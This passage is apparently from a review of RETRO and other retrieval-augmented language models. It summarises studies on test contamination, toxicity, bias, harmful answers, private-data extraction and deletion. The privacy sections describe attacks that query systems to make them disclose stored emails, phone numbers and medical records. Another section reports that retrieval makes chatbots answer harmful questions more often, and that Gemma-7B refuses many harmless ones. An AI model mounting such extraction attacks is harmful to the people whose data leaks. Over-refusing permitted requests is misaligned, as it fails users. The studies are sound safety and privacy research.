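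Test perplexity hardly changed until the limit on shared tokens passed about 32, and then it dropped sharply. Models trained with less overlap had not learned to use the retrieved text and did worse on Natural Questions. But a model limited to fewer than 38 shared tokens eventually did about as well as those with looser limits, though it learned more slowly. A developer could therefore probably keep near-copies out of the training neighbours by training for longer and keeping passages with moderate overlap.

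Shao and colleagues studied the effect of removing copies of the test text itself. Unlike RETRO, their system puts retrieved documents in the prompt of Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. The stricter their filter, the less retrieval helped the model predict text, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from shared wording. Some benefit remained even after they removed every document that shared a run of eight words with the test text. Scores on Natural Questions barely changed. DeepMind's claim that retrieval helps with new text therefore holds up in this system, but bits per byte and perplexity are poor measures of how much it helps.

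### Leakage through web search

Newer systems search the live web during a test, so leakage can occur even if the test questions were never in the training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) described cases where a search returns the test question together with its answer in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. In the workshop version, they found that this happened for about 3% of questions on three common benchmarks, through copies of the datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Accuracy on the affected questions fell when they blocked the site.

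*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six medical benchmarks with a measure much like DeepMind's. The measure is the length of the longest run of text that a question shares with a web page, divided by the length of the question. A language model also judged whether the page gave the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the paper's main test system found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Finding the question without the answer did not reliably help. In RETRO's text-prediction tests, by contrast, almost any shared wording improves the score.

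Frequent leakage doesn't always inflate a score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 97% without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it. Across the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues estimated the inflation at up to 4%. They recommend testing such systems on a closed collection of documents, which researchers can check for test questions beforehand. RETRO's fixed database already allowed this kind of check, but DeepMind's filter was too weak to catch many of the copies.

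## What later studies found about toxicity, privacy and deletion

Because DeepMind never released RETRO, the later evidence on toxicity, bias and privacy comes from a rebuilt version and from other systems that retrieve text. Most of the other systems are ordinary language models that receive retrieved passages in their prompt, so their results may not apply to RETRO.

Models seem to use retrieved text more readily when it is in the prompt than when it arrives through cross-attention, as it does in RETRO. Wang and colleagues, who also rebuilt RETRO, tested both approaches on Natural Questions. When all the passages went through the encoder, as in DeepMind's design, RETRO answered 40.9% of the questions correctly. An ordinary model that they fine-tuned to read passages in its prompt answered 50.9% correctly. When they put the best passage into RETRO's own input and sent only the rest through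 the encoder, its score rose to 54.1%. RETRO may therefore copy less than studies of prompt-based systems suggest.

### Toxicity and accuracy in the rebuilt RETRO

Wang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, as DeepMind had for Gopher, to estimate how often their 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO produced toxic text. They compared it with an ordinary GPT-style model of the same size that they had trained for the comparison. RETRO searched either its own training corpus or Wikipedia.

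| Model | Database | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO | Training corpus | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 35% | 73% | 25% |

RETRO's output was slightly more toxic than GPT's when it retrieved from the training corpus and slightly less toxic when it retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages retrieved from the training corpus had an average toxicity score of 0.177, higher than the 0.146 of the text RETRO generated, while the Wikipedia passages averaged 0.132. But the share of toxic outputs differed by only five percentage points between the two databases, and even with Wikipedia RETRO was toxic nearly as often as GPT, so most of the toxicity probably comes from the model's weights.

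Wang and colleagues suggest that toxic prompts retrieve toxic passages, which then make the output more toxic. They report a larger increase in toxicity on toxic prompts than on others, but the evidence for the difference is weak. The average toxicity score of the worst output rose from 0.64 to 0.66 on toxic prompts and from 0.39 to 0.40 on the others, and the frequencies of toxic output in their table rose by about the same amount on both.

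They also tried filtering, by having RETRO fetch the five or ten nearest passages and use only the two least toxic. This changed the overall frequency by one point at most. They suggest that passages further down the list are less similar to the prompt, so the model makes little use of them. The result casts doubt on DeepMind's suggestion of filtering toxic text out of the database, because the search would then also return less similar passages. Switching to a cleaner collection worked slightly better.

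Comparing the same two models also tests DeepMind's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations. Retrieval helped, but much less than DeepMind's beaver sample might suggest. When the models always chose the most likely next token, 39.9% of the named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in GPT's output had no support in the reference text, compared with 37.4% for RETRO. When the models sampled their output more randomly, the figures were 52.4% for GPT and 52.1% for RETRO.

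### Bias and harmful answers in prompt-based systems

DeepMind warned that retrieval could amplify bias. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested this in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) by controlling how much stereotyped content the document collections contained. They used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that can draw out stereotyped answers, to measure bias about gender, race, age and religion in English, Japanese and Chinese. The models often significantly amplified the bias in the retrieved documents, even when the models themselves showed little bias.

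*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval's effect on fairness depends heavily on model size, and proposes two remedies for small models. One of them, filtering out biased passages after retrieval, improved fairness without hurting performance. That is a better result than Wang and colleagues had with toxicity, perhaps because a model that reads passages in its prompt depends on them more.

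An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieval makes models more likely to answer harmful questions. They gave eleven models 5,592 such questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia in the prompt, and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. Eight models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

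Harmful passages explain only a little of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained unsafe material, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when all five paragraphs were safe. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added knowledge from its weights, although it was instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents but doesn't carry over to summarising sources.

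The effect varied widely between models. With safe documents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Google's Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions, so it looked safe partly because it was bad at using the documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested the possible causes separately. They gave five open models harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with related documents that did not, or with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the document contained the answer. With related documents, three models were about as safe as they were without retrieval, or safer, while Phi-4 and especially Qwen 2.5 were less safe. The models were safest with random documents, so a longer prompt alone does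 not cause the problem.

This supports An and colleagues' finding about safe documents, but only for some models. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, and neither covers the strongest current systems.

These results have little bearing on RETRO itself, because DeepMind trained it to predict text and did not train it to refuse harmful requests, so retrieval had no refusals to undermine. They matter for anyone who adds retrieval to a chatbot and assumes that a clean database will keep it safe.

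### Private data in the database and the weights

Borgeaud and colleagues had suggested adding private data only through the database. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, tested that idea on kNN-LM, which stores every context in a corpus together with the token that followed it. At each step, the system finds the stored contexts closest to the current text and turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution. It then mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

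$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is a possible next token, and λ sets the weight given to the database. The private data were about 500,000 Enron emails, and the language model was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Huang and colleagues attacked the system as an outside user might. They counted how many real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses they recovered from the 1,000 most promising outputs, and how many of 5,000 outputs closely matched a real email.

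| Where the emails were | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights only | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Database only | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Weights and database | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that a private database leaks more than privately trained weights. The database did leak more identifiers, but it produced slightly fewer close matches, so the two look about equally risky. Moving private data from the weights to the database did not protect it from people who could query the system.

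Cleaning the data worked much better, provided that it covered the model's training data as well as the database. When the researchers replaced the identifiers in the database but the model that processed the user's text had trained on the original emails, they could still recover 16 to 23 identifiers. When that model had trained only on cleaned emails, they recovered none in most versions of the test and one in the worst. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 16.12 to at most 16.83. RETRO would also need to be trained on cleaned data.

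Huang and colleagues point out that the exact rates may not apply to RETRO. In kNN-LM, a stored token directly raises the probability of that token in the output. In RETRO, retrieved text affects the output only through the encoder and cross-attention.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, measured how often systems that put retrieved text in the prompt disclose that text. Their databases held either the Enron emails or 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and each query retrieved two records. They sent 250 queries designed to make the system reveal its records, but not to find any particular information. GPT-3.5-turbo repeated at least 20 consecutive tokens from the database in response to 116 of the queries on the emails and 115 on the medical conversations. When the queries targeted particular diseases, the number rose to 183 of 250.

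Simple defences had limited success. Reordering the retrieved records by relevance had almost no effect. Summarising them before passing them to the main model roughly halved disclosure in the untargeted test, but it helped little against targeted queries and in one case increased the number of identifiers disclosed. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) have since reviewed the proposed defences systematically and assessed how mature they are.

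Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval can reduce how much training data a model leaks. They tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters whose training data included the Enron emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 queries extracted 245 email addresses. With unrelated Wikipedia text in the prompt, they extracted two. Random characters in the prompt reduced the number only to 62, so the presence of extra characters does not fully explain the drop. In another test, the model reconstructed 213 of 1,000 training emails from their openings without retrieval, and between 33 and 70 with retrieval, depending on the database.

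This benefit probably doesn't carry over to RETRO. Zeng and colleagues used databases that did not contain GPT-Neo's training text, whereas RETRO searches its own training text and could retrieve the record someone is trying to extract. When they used a different collection of emails as the database, the model disclosed 65 phone numbers from it. Retrieval also left the model's weights unchanged, so turning it off would remove the protection. Zeng and colleagues did not test models trained with retrieval.

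### Keeping text out of the weights

Deleting a passage from RETRO's database does not remove what the model's weights have memorised. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by putting copyrighted or private text only in the database, not in the training data. They trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and permissively licensed material, mostly code.

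The model was weak on kinds of text it hadn't trained on. On eight such collections, including news, emails and clinical notes, its average perplexity was 19.0, compared with 11.3 for Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on restricted text. Adding a database with kNN-LM lowered the average to 12.0, but putting retrieved passages in the prompt lowered it only to 16.9. The performance lost by keeping text out of the weights therefore depends heavily on the retrieval method, and Min and colleagues did not test RETRO's. They also built a separate database for each collection, which makes the search easier than in one large mixed database. kNN-LM was considerably slower than the model alone.

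To test removal, they measured how well the system predicted each of the seven Harry Potter novels with the other six in the database, and again with none of them. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for the weights alone. Removal therefore undid about four fifths of the gain from the database, and other books in it probably account for the rest. The novel being predicted was never in the database, so the result shows that the model lost the benefit of related books. It does not directly test whether someone could recover a deleted novel, although little of the text should be recoverable from weights that never trained on it.

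Min and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still copy restricted text while that text remains in the database. They also warn that training on many old, out-of-copyright books could make toxicity and racial bias worse.

A different approach is to train on the sensitive text without encouraging the model to memorise the facts in it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and stored them in a database. During training, the model learned to query the database where a fact was needed, and the loss excluded the tokens of the answer. RETRO's loss counts every token, so training encourages the model to store facts in its weights whenever retrieval doesn't supply them.

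They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors, by removing the facts about 5% of them. A statistical test found no significant difference between the result and a model that had never trained on those authors. Deletion did not harm the system's other abilities, while a leading method that retrains the weights to forget caused some loss. A newer design in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which stores short pieces of free text and can learn from ordinary web pages, passed the same test.

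Both groups also tested their models with the database turned off, to see what knowledge the weights still contained. In the table, T-REx tests whether a model can complete a sentence that is missing a fact, TriviaQA and PopQA test question answering, and FactScore is the percentage of supported statements in generated biographies.

| System and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
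|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Much of the knowledge has moved from the weights to the database, but some remains in the weights. Feldman and colleagues take the large drops as proof that it moved. With the database off, however, their model still did almost as well as an ordinary one on PopQA and better on FactScore. Some of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, for example about a person's nationality or occupation, but Zhao and colleagues also say that the weights retain some knowledge.

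In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked individual deletions in the 382-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues released. They ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted a fact, including its known aliases, and asked about it with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the 38.5% on T-REx, and it may be too optimistic. Raeesi and Roed used a setting that encouraged the model to request facts from the database, and these requests returned "unknown" when retrieval was off. A model trained to copy what the database returns may repeat "unknown" even when its weights could supply the answer. The tests also differ in difficulty and scoring, so it is unclear how much knowledge remains.

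The model gave deleted facts more often with retrieval on. After deletion, it still answered correctly in 0.7% of cases with the original database, and in 13.6% with small databases that the researchers had filled with other ways to reach the same answer. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for its seat of government still led to Washington, D.C. Before any deletion, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions correctly with the small databases, so it kept roughly two fifths of its correct answers.

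RETRO's database would be harder to clean than any of these. It holds passages instead of separate facts, and the same fact may appear in thousands of them in different words. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting every entry whose embedding is close to the deleted entry's. They have not tested this, and in a database like RETRO's it would also remove passages nobody asked to delete.
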